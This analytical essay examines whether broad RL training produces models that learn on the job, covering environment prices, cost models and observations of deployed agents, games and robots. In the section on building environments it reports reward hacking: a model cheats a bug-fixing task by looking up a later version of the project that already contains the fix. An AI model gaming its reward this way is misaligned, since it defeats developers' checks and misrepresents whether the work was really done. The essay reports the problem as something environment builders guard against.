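Training a model on many different tasks might teach it how to learn, so that it needs no preparation for a new task. Amodei's case for broad training depends on something like this.

The clearest controlled demonstration is *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós and colleagues, 2023), which trained small models on very simple linear regression tasks. Each task had its own hidden weights for turning inputs into an output. The model saw some inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for another input. The researchers varied the number of tasks but kept total training the same, so more tasks meant less practice on each.

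When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved as if no other tasks existed. Given examples from a new task, it made the best prediction it could from a blend of the tasks it knew, and got it wrong. Above a threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks, it learned much like a model trained on an unlimited supply, and it could work out new tasks from their examples. This behaviour is a mistake if one assumes that every task comes from the training set, but it allowed the model to handle tasks from outside the set.

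The experiment shows that training on enough different tasks can enable a system to learn new tasks rather than only recall the ones it was trained on. But every new task was still a linear regression, and the threshold of 2,900 tasks applies only to that set-up. Nobody can infer from it how many office tasks or computer games a system would have to train on to become a general learner.

DeepMind tried the idea with games in its work on human-timescale adaptation, from the same year. Its agents trained on a vast range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, and learned to explore and adapt within a few attempts at tasks held back from training. Like the levels of CoinRun, however, the new tasks came from a generator that the developers had built, so the results don't show how well the agents would adapt in a world that someone else designed.

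There is less evidence from language models. In the programming experiment, practicing on four times as many problems did not make the skill carry over further, but the 256 problems all came from one programming site, so they are a weak test of variety. The number of tasks can also be a misleading measure, since the artificial-language experiment found that the arrangement of the training steps mattered as well as their number. A better test would train copies of one large model on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 kinds of task, give each copy the same total amount of practice, and then try them on kinds of task that other people had designed.

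Such a test would be expensive, and most of the models in these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Yue and colleagues and Yang compared models with up to 32 billion parameters, and many had 8 billion or fewer. Larger models start with more skills that training can combine, so they may gain more from the same practice. Short training runs may also miss effects that appear only in longer ones. In the artificial language, imitating successful attempts beat reinforcement learning early on, and the learned shortcuts overtook single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning could take a model beyond what its base version can do. Outsiders cannot check this for the leading commercial systems, because they would need the version from before reinforcement learning as well as the one the company sells.

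## What it costs to prepare a model task by task

When a model never succeeds at a task, it learns almost nothing from rewards alone, so someone has to supply practice material easy enough for it to sometimes succeed. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling such material to AI developers in the form of RL environments. Their prices help determine which kinds of work are worth preparing a model for.

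### Building an environment

For Epoch AI's FAQ on RL environments, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups. In one of their examples, the model works in a copy of Excel. It gets a raw dataset and an instruction to make a table of revenue by region, and a grader, usually an automatic program, compares its table with a reference solution. The instruction and the grader make up one task, and the same copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments often contain only one task. The builder takes a software project at a point when some of its tests were failing, asks the model to fix the fault, and reruns the tests.

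Engineers build the software, but according to SemiAnalysis, finance professionals define the financial tasks, doctors the medical ones and lawyers the legal ones. These specialists write the instructions and expected solutions and decide how to score an attempt. Where no simple check exists, they may write a rubric, a marking scheme that a language model can apply. AI companies hire them through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, typically for at least three months.

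Quality control is the hard part, because training rewards whatever raises the score, including cheating. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this problem, known as reward hacking, was their main concern, and one founder said that preventing it took many rounds of testing.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A task that the model always fails may be impossible, so a builder may ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least about 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one. The copied software stays useful for longer, and SemiAnalysis reports that developers reuse it for later models.

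### What buyers pay

| Item | Reported price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One practice task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain (one interviewee) |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
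| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain (two founders) |

The figures for total spending are less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Even if Anthropic spent that much, the sum would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion they give for OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. SemiAnalysis believed that Surge alone had annual revenue of close to $1 billion. It also reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies, but at $20,000 each, 300 would cost only $6 million. By mid-2026 Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, put the revenue of the whole expert-data industry at billions of dollars a year, though he gave no source.

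Developers also pay for the computing power that the model uses while it practises. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this cost from 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task five times across training runs, the total is $2,400. This assumes 500,000 tokens per attempt, which was a forecast for the following year. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt reported for August 2025, the total is $480. The estimate also uses the price that customers pay for Grok 4, on the grounds that a developer gives up that income when it uses its chips for training. It is therefore too high for a company with chips to spare.

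Preparing a model for a new kind of work takes many practice tasks. A copy of a website for $20,000 and a hypothetical set of 100 tasks at $800 each would come to $100,000, before computing costs. Patel suggests the true cost may be much higher. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and points to job advertisements for people who turn old documents into polished Word files.

### Patel's argument from the spending

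In December 2025 Patel argued that this industry is itself a sign that human-level AI is not close. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Either models will soon learn on the job as people do, or they won't.
2. If they will, training them in advance to use a browser or Excel is pointless.
3. If they won't, human-level AI is not near, because no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even one job.
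4. AI companies are paying a great deal for this training.
5. The companies therefore seem to expect that their models will go on generalising poorly and learning little on the job.

The conclusion is about what the companies expect, and they could be wrong.

Patel's best example is a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects to the amount of training this approach would require. A laboratory that prepares its slides differently would need separate training, and the biologist's job includes many other small judgements that change from day to day. A new colleague could learn these from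 a few spoken corrections.

Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the industry to the expert systems of earlier decades, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Specialists now write out examples of their reasoning, and training copies these into the model. The comparison is fair about how the knowledge gets in, but less fair about the result. Practice on a few dozen programming problems can make a model somewhat better at unrelated ones, while a rule in an expert system has no such effect.

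### Would the preparation be pointless?

Patel anticipates the reply that even if every copy of a model could learn to use a browser on the job, it would be cheaper for the developer to teach the skill once. A $300,000 copy of Slack costs three cents a session when spread over ten million sessions. Patel later granted that developers can train models very inefficiently and still make a large profit, because they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

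He answers that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company or situation, which nobody can teach once for everyone. This is a good reason to doubt that prepared models can take over whole jobs. But it doesn't support the inference drawn from spending, because many of the environments on sale are for common tools such as browsers, spreadsheets and Slack. A company would have reason to buy those environments whether or not it expected its models to learn on the job.

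People are expensive to prepare too. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger thezvi's reply to an earlier essay of Patel's, points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency. Many employees in other fields cost more than they earn for years. Patel's claim that human labour is valuable because it needs no elaborate training is therefore too simple, but it is stronger when applied to each additional skill. The biologist had finished her education before she saw these slides, and most of a pre-trained model's training is likewise complete before it is given a new task. Patel objects that the model still needs a great deal of new material at that point, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

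Amodei denies that preparation and on-the-job learning are alternatives. He told Patel in their February 2026 interview that RL environments are meant to provide broad data from which the model generalises, as GPT-2 did from web text. Patel gives a fuller version of this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Practice in thousands of varied environments might teach a model to plan, recover from errors and pick up new skills within a session. If its input could also hold six months of experience, the model might learn a job without any change to its weights, and the preparation would have made that learning possible.

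Patel considers this an open question. He cites Amodei's remark that a model may do worse on long inputs if its developer trained it on shorter ones. He asks why practice on office work should carry over to building a business if practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones. The remark is weak evidence, as he partly admits. The experiments on task variety don't settle the question either, because the clearest of them used tiny models and simple equations.

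The tasks that AI companies buy are consistent with both views. One founder told Barber and Denain that the companies look mainly for tasks that are valuable and easy to measure, which suggests that they want those particular skills. But another said that maths tasks carry over less well to other abilities, and an interviewee thought that maths might be shrinking as a share of the market. A researcher wanted tasks that draw on skills common to many tasks. These comments suggest that buyers expect some carry-over.

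Firms also have a commercial reason to buy environments. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi writes that more RL data clearly works, while learning on the fly doesn't, and asks what would happen to that learning when a new model arrives every two months. A firm that expects on-the-job learning in two years should still buy an environment that pays for itself in one. It may also want the environment as insurance in case its forecast is wrong.

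Patel's December essay doesn't address this possibility, which badly weakens the inference from what companies spend to what they believe. Anthropic's public statements also count against that inference. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei thought continual learning might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both have a product to sell, but their forecasts show that a company can buy environments and still say it expects models to learn on the job soon.

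### Preparing a model to do AI research

A developer might not need to prepare models for most jobs if it could prepare one to do AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, expects that once models are superhuman programmers, research will speed up enough to produce on-the-job learning within the same year. Models that could learn on the job would no longer need to be prepared for each task.

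In December 2025 Patel found this very implausible. He compared it to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. People have tried to work out how general learning works for most of a century, and he doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn would succeed. He also said that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's slides, so he thought the purchases suggested a different plan.

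In December 2025 Patel expected human-level AI in a decade or two. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he forecast systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly within a year. He changed his mind because models had begun solving well-defined open problems in mathematics in large numbers, though they showed little ability to pose important new ones. He argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, where a developer mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better and can measure that. He also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI.

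In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job. But he no longer accepts that human-level AI must be far off if models don't soon learn on the job. He now thinks that models without this ability could help to invent it.

One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure and building the data and environments needed to measure it. Patel answers that some measures don't depend on any particular job, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. He also reports a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public pre-training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs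 did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields.

This answers Wu for pre-training but not for RL environments. A few months earlier, Patel had described how those environments draw on the knowledge of lawyers, consultants and Word specialists, which filtering web text can't replace. His forecast therefore depends on automated researchers finding a method that needs far less of their expertise. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, doubts that they will. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI research, which will make experiments much easier, but not to make their successors fundamentally different. Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on cheap tasks, is also cautious. Erdil's median date for full automation is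 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Which tasks repay their preparation

If no such breakthrough comes, which tasks developers prepare a model for will depend on prices. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task, ranked by how often people use a model for them, and the task of rank $r$ has 1,000,000 divided by $r$ uses a year. The most common task then has 1,000,000 uses, the tenth 100,000 and the last 100. Suppose also that each use earns the developer $1, and that the developer prepares the model for a task only if a year's income from that task covers the cost.

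With a preparation cost of $c$ dollars per task, the developer prepares the first $N = 1{,}000{,}000 / c$ tasks. They account for this share of all uses:

$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10{,}000}}$$

| Cost of preparing one task | Tasks that repay it | Share of all uses | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | 30% | $1 million |
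| $10,000 | 100 | 53% | $1 million |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 76% | $1 million |
| $100 | 10,000 | 100% | $1 million |

Ten prepared tasks cover nearly a third of the demand, so a model can be very useful while still unprepared for 9,990 of the 10,000 kinds of task. Each tenfold fall in the price of preparing a task adds about 23 percentage points to that coverage. Total spending stays the same because the developer prepares more tasks as the price falls. A developer could therefore spend heavily on environments even if each task were cheap to prepare, which is another reason to be cautious about treating high spending as evidence that preparation is expensive.

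If the preparation lasted five years instead of one, 50 tasks would each repay $100,000, and together they cover 46% of uses. A task with only 100 uses a year would repay the same cost in one year if each use were worth $1,000, which is one reason developers prepare models for specialised work such as AI research.

In the model so far, preparing for one task does nothing for the others. Suppose that preparing the ten most common tasks at $100,000 each makes all the rest 90% cheaper. Another 90 tasks then repay their cost, and coverage rises from 30% to 53%. If practice on enough tasks produced a general learner, coverage would rise to 100%. All 10,000 tasks together bring in about $9.8 million a year, so the developer could afford to prepare up to 97 of them at full price in the hope of producing a general learner. Nobody knows how many tasks that would take for real office work.

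Carry-over between tasks also changes which ones are worth paying to prepare a model for. The 200th-ranked task brings in $5,000 a year, too little to justify spending $100,000 on that task alone, but the spending might be justified if practice on it made hundreds of other tasks cheaper to prepare for.

### Letting models prepare models

Automation has gone furthest in coding. SemiAnalysis describes how SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, was built from 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. The pipeline keeps changes that fixed a described problem and included tests. A language model reads each project's files and writes installation instructions. The pipeline then accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the original fix and every test that failed passes after it. This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 21 proposed changes. Another method, SWE-smith,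 uses a program or a language model to add bugs to working code and keeps the bugs that break a test.

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-hosting site GitHub. Making that many tasks by hand would have cost almost $5 million, even at $200 each, the bottom of Barber and Denain's range.

These methods work because programmers had already written the code, the tests and in many cases the fixes. Nobody has left a similar record of the biologist's decisions about her slides. The automatic check is also incomplete, because it confirms only that the original fix passes. The tests may still reject a different correct fix, a fault that OpenAI's engineers found in well-known coding benchmarks.

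Copies of commercial software have been harder to automate. A researcher told Barber and Denain that people commonly have a model quickly build a buggy website, which is useless for training. Patel expects better coding models to build faithful copies in time, and notes that rebuilding an application is itself a good coding exercise. Some companies also have models write the grading rubrics, though SemiAnalysis found in January 2026 that people still wrote most of them. Coding models have improved a lot since then, so these prices may already be out of date.

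Erdil and colleagues argue against cheap automatic tasks altogether. Such tasks tend to be less varied and give weaker feedback, so a developer that saves a few hundred dollars on a task may waste thousands of dollars of computing. The argument is reasonable, but their company, Mechanize, sells environments. They also predicted that AI companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but Barber and Denain's interviewees later reported mostly lower prices. If poor tasks have been holding models back, better ones should bring a sudden improvement, but *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* is sceptical that they will.

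### Tasks that differ by firm and by day

Cheaper preparation helps much less when the work varies from place to place. If 1,000 firms in the model above share the uses of each task equally, but each firm does it differently enough to need separate preparation, the most common task has only 1,000 uses at each firm. When preparation costs $1,000, that is the only task that repays the cost, and coverage falls from 76% to 10%. When it costs $100,000, no task repays the cost.

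If the task also changes every day, each version has fewer than three uses, and preparation has to cost less than $3. For that price a firm can put a few instructions and examples into the model's input, but it cannot commission an environment.

Some firms do pay to have a model trained for their own work. SemiAnalysis reports that start-ups train small open models for a single customer's tasks, such as handling support tickets, at about a fifth of the cost of OpenAI's equivalent service. It considered OpenAI's version too unstable and expensive for most customers. Such training suits a large firm with a steady stream of similar work, but not a biologist with a new batch of slides.

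Patel and thezvi disagree about how far instructions can replace training. Patel compares relying on instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. No student would learn to play that way. thezvi replies that a model can take in far more notes than a student and can try again from the same starting point as often as its user likes. He thinks a good collection of past examples would solve much of Patel's trouble getting a model to write in his style. That seems likely for matters of taste, which examples convey well, but less likely for skills that take practice.

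Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi also quotes, suggests that the model could run the training itself. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that RL could work much the same way. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but he regards these as differences of degree. If both gaps closed, the training that Patel calls impractical for the biologist's slides might take no more effort than her corrections. But changing the weights so often would risk abruptly overwriting what the model has already learned. Transformer reports that researchers have known of this "catastrophic forgetting" for more than 35 years and that it still affects large language models.

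For some work, there is no training environment to buy. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same broken program and compare the results, but Patel points out that nobody can do this with an election, a court case or a new business. The result may take years, and no one can rerun events to find out which decision mattered. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises a broader argument from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep updating what it knows, and they have founded a company on this idea. Even if they are right, how much a prepared model is limited by not updating depends on how quickly its knowledge goes out of date. That may take years for the layout of a spreadsheet and a day for the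 state of a negotiation.

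## How deployed systems cope with work they were not prepared for

Prices indicate which tasks a developer has reason to prepare a model for. People can find out how models handle other tasks by observing deployed models. These tasks are real and include the awkward parts that benchmark designers leave out, but nobody controls the conditions. An observer rarely knows whether the training data contained something similar, how many attempts failed before the one shown, or how much a person helped.

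### A game released after training

Slay the Spire 2 came out in March 2026, too late for GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. Players fight with cards, add new ones to their deck between battles, and start over when they die. OpenAI reports that Sol beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges, in a run shared by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Sol played through Codex, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and was not built for card games. OpenAI does not say which character Sol played, how many attempts it made, or whether it could look up advice online.

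The sequel is also not entirely new. It keeps the basic gameplay of the first Slay the Spire, a very popular game that people have discussed online for years and that Sol had also beaten. The win is good evidence that Sol can apply what it knows to unfamiliar cards and enemies, but weaker evidence that it could learn a game with no famous predecessor.

An informal experiment from the time of the sequel's release suggests how much the predecessor can matter. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* describes spending $100 to have Claude models play the game through software that turned its state into text and let the models keep notes between runs. In four games as the Necrobinder, a character new to the sequel, they never beat the first act's boss. The Necrobinder's skeletal companion, Osty, absorbs damage that gets past the player's own defences, and one starting card deals extra damage equal to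 Osty's health, so strengthening Osty helps both defence and attack. The models received this information every turn but never built a strategy on it.

Claude Opus 4.6 then played the Ironclad, a character carried over from the first game, and got deep into the second act. It faced a new boss there, a sandworm that starts a countdown and gives the player cards that delay it. Opus reasoned that the effect of reaching zero was unknown, so the safe choice was to leave the cards unplayed and see what happened, and it died in four turns.

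The difference between the characters is consistent with the models relying on knowledge of the first game, but the Ironclad is also simpler to play, and a handful of games is weak evidence. That knowledge also sometimes hurt their play. In run after run, the models refused new cards to keep the deck small, which makes sense late in the game but is disastrous at the start, when the deck is weak.

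In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a public benchmark on which five model set-ups won no games at the lowest difficulty, where the developer puts the human win rate at 16%. With their own harness, the agent won 3 games out of 10, and 6 out of 10 when the harness also supplied strategy guides. They warn that this improvement could be chance. Three wins in ten would fit a true win rate from about 11% to 60%, so the comparison with the human win rate is also uncertain.

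The harness also plays part of the game. In a typical run, the main model makes 67 strategic decisions, while simple rules or a faster model handle about 500 smaller ones. A win in this set-up is therefore weaker evidence of the main model's ability than a win in Codex would be, if the Codex run had no such help.

Training a system on a specific game does not guarantee that it will win. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes AscensionAI, which learned the first Slay the Spire by reinforcement learning and won none of its published test games. A general model can at least read what a new card does, which may help more than extensive practice.

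### Research questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to observe open-ended work without giving the model access to the answers. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model have changed in ways that may make its predictions unreliable.

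An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics chips and access to the web. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People intervened to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

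Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early approaches, but that the agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into difficulty. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. Although it had about 110 hours left, it never changed course and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

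A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, including that the agent had hand-picked its examples. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they needed to run a better experiment or start over. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

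Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness had caused the problems. Sol found a real dataset that had switched to new conditions, which was an improvement on the artificial ones, but its experiments were again too small and again contributed nothing new. It also managed its resources badly, but in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days.

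The division between engineering and judgement matches what developers can train for, because a program can check whether code runs but cannot reliably assess whether an experiment is worth running. Unfamiliarity with the subject did not cause the failures, since machine-learning papers are plentiful online. In mathematics, where Lean can check each step of a proof, Astra has proved conjectures that were open until this year.

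Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, because they reliably rejected the bad drafts. If that worked, developers could train systems in research judgement ahead of time, as they do with other skills. But the experiment included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. More seriously, there was no human comparison under the same conditions. The original authors had months, and a competent researcher new to the question might also fail to produce a publishable paper in six days. But she would probably not stop early with a rejected draft and most of her budget left, so the agents' poor use of time is better evidence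 of a weakness than the rejections are.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The weakness does not extend to every long project, since an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app in an earlier experiment with a similar set-up.

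### Robots in new places

Patel thinks the dependence on preparation is clearest in robotics. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so the hardware must be good enough. He thinks the robots lack a system that learns as people do. Without one, companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

The remote-control example shows that better software would make existing robots far more useful. It is less convincing about learning speed, since the operator succeeds quickly partly because a lifetime of handling objects has taught her how a wet plate or a loose sleeve behaves. A robot might need equally rich experience, gathered once, and then little training for each new task.

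Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 offers some evidence on how much training each task still takes. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the model, released in July, as its first to control an entire humanoid robot. The company's video shows robots changing a lightbulb, tying a rubbish bag and responding to a request to put a watering can into a bin on the bottom shelf, for which the robot walks to the table and picks up the can. According to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*, the developers had trained the model specifically for every task in the video, using remote operation by people, video examples and simulations.

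According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, the model can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. That would avoid much of the work of starting again with each machine, though learning to move a new arm is different from working out what to do with an unfamiliar object.

Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced on 10 November 2026, has worked on live production lines. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, took metal brackets out of boxes of loose parts and laid them on trays in the order each car required. DeepMind reports a success rate of 96%. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that the models improved greatly over a few weeks of more training and lost very little performance when they moved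 into the factory.

A small loss would be a good sign, because lighting, clutter and the position of the boxes all change between a laboratory and a factory. But Cardenas, whose company makes the robot, gave no figure for the loss. The robot had also been trained for weeks on this specific task, so the pilot mostly tests a prepared skill in a new place.

In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, DeepMind reported that the model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task. These are relative increases, so a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. Neither the pilot figure nor the laboratory figures distinguish between objects and places the model had trained on and new ones.

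In UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular scenarios and the ability to do many kinds of task. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult. If the 96% applied to each bracket, with independent errors and no corrections, a tray of ten would be entirely right only about two-thirds of the time. A factory therefore has a strong reason to pay for more training on its own parts, even if the robot already handles other parts fairly well.

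Some of that training is becoming automatic. DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to turn one real scene into thousands of simulated ones and to investigate why tasks failed. This could make it much cheaper to prepare a robot for a new factory without making the robot any better at work it was not prepared for. To measure that ability, DeepMind could send the same robot to a third plant, give it brackets of unfamiliar shapes with no further training, and publish separate success rates for old and new parts. Having a person operate the robot by remote control on the same parts would show how much of any failure was due to the hardware.

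### Slow adoption and missing abilities

According to US Census figures, about 18% of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. One explanation for these figures is that any technology spreads slowly. However capable the model is, a firm needs time to give it access to records, decide who checks the output and who answers for mistakes, and change how people work.

Patel calls this explanation "cope" for missing capabilities. Following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away. A model with the abilities of a human employee should fit in even faster, because it could read a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Hiring it would also carry less risk, because an employer can't be sure how good an applicant is but could make more copies of a model that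 already did the job well. Patel reasons that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on such models if they existed, since office workers earn tens of trillions.

The argument works well against the idea that models already match human employees and only habit keeps firms from using them. But firms have built their procedures around people. An immigrant arrives able to sign a contract, attend a meeting and take the blame, so the employer has little to reorganise. A model that does some parts of a job very well and others badly forces a firm to divide the work differently, which takes time. The abilities that Patel says models lack may therefore be one cause of their slow spread, and the need to reorganise can be another at the same firm.

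The Census figures aren't enough to decide between them, because a company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has handed its customer service over to AI. The share of firms using AI could also rise either because models improved or because managers got used to them.

New firms would provide better evidence, because they have no old procedures to change. If a start-up gives models work that established firms still give to people, the obstacle at the established firms is probably how they are organised. If it hires people for that work, the models probably can't do it. The timing of changes within firms would help too. If a company starts using a better model for new kinds of work within weeks of its release, with the same staff and permissions as before, the earlier model's ability was the limit.

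In an even more direct test, a large employer could pick teams at random, give a model in those teams the same files, tools and instructions as a new employee, and compare the model's work with the new employees' after one month and after six. Poor work in the first month might only show that the model lacked local knowledge. If the new employees had overtaken it by the sixth month, the likely reason would be that the model does not learn on the job, as Patel argues.

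### Getting better with practice

In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026. He expected it to be real progress, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Buyers need to know whether a model actually improves with experience, because a product's name is not evidence that it does.

Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game, played mainly with cards, in which the player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the tested section once. Models play it repeatedly and may keep notes, but only the last playthroughs count towards their score.

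The first results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found in July that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, even over 30 playthroughs. A good player avoids "fatigue", which uses up cards and ends the day early. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. With advice from an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

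Kirgis and colleagues cited this result to support their own finding that agents lack creativity in solving problems once their first ideas fail, but the result is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page now measures learning by comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. It scores each run by the better of its last two playthroughs, so a long run gets no more lucky chances than a short one. In July, models did about the same in long runs as in short ones, or worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in long runs than in short ones in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two to three more.

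These gains are probably real, though the best one comes from a single setting, and Epoch AI had by then cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. The models' weights stay fixed, so they can carry forward what they learn only through their notes and the summaries of earlier play. An outside audit by Generality Labs found that the models' notes often contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes. Generality Labs thought the set-up understated the models' ability to learn. Epoch AI replied that keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

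GPT-6 Astra avoided much of the difficulty by discovering how to exploit one card that made fatigue and travel far less important. The best human player had done the same. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of a single trick. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but finding such a trick is also a way of solving an unfamiliar problem, and earlier models had used the card without discovering this use.

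Higher scores on this game do not always come from practice. A new model may start out better, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did compared with models from a year earlier, and developers could have trained on similar games after the July report drew attention to this one. Comparing long and short runs removes the first problem but only part of the second, since that training might also have taught a model to take notes on games of this type.

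A workplace is harder to learn from than a game with fixed rules and a score at the end of every playthrough. To test whether a model learns on the job, a firm would have to keep using one version of it. The firm could let one copy build up notes for six months, start another with empty notes, and give both the same new tasks. If the two did equally well, any improvement the firm had noticed must have come from something else, perhaps from employees learning to write better instructions.
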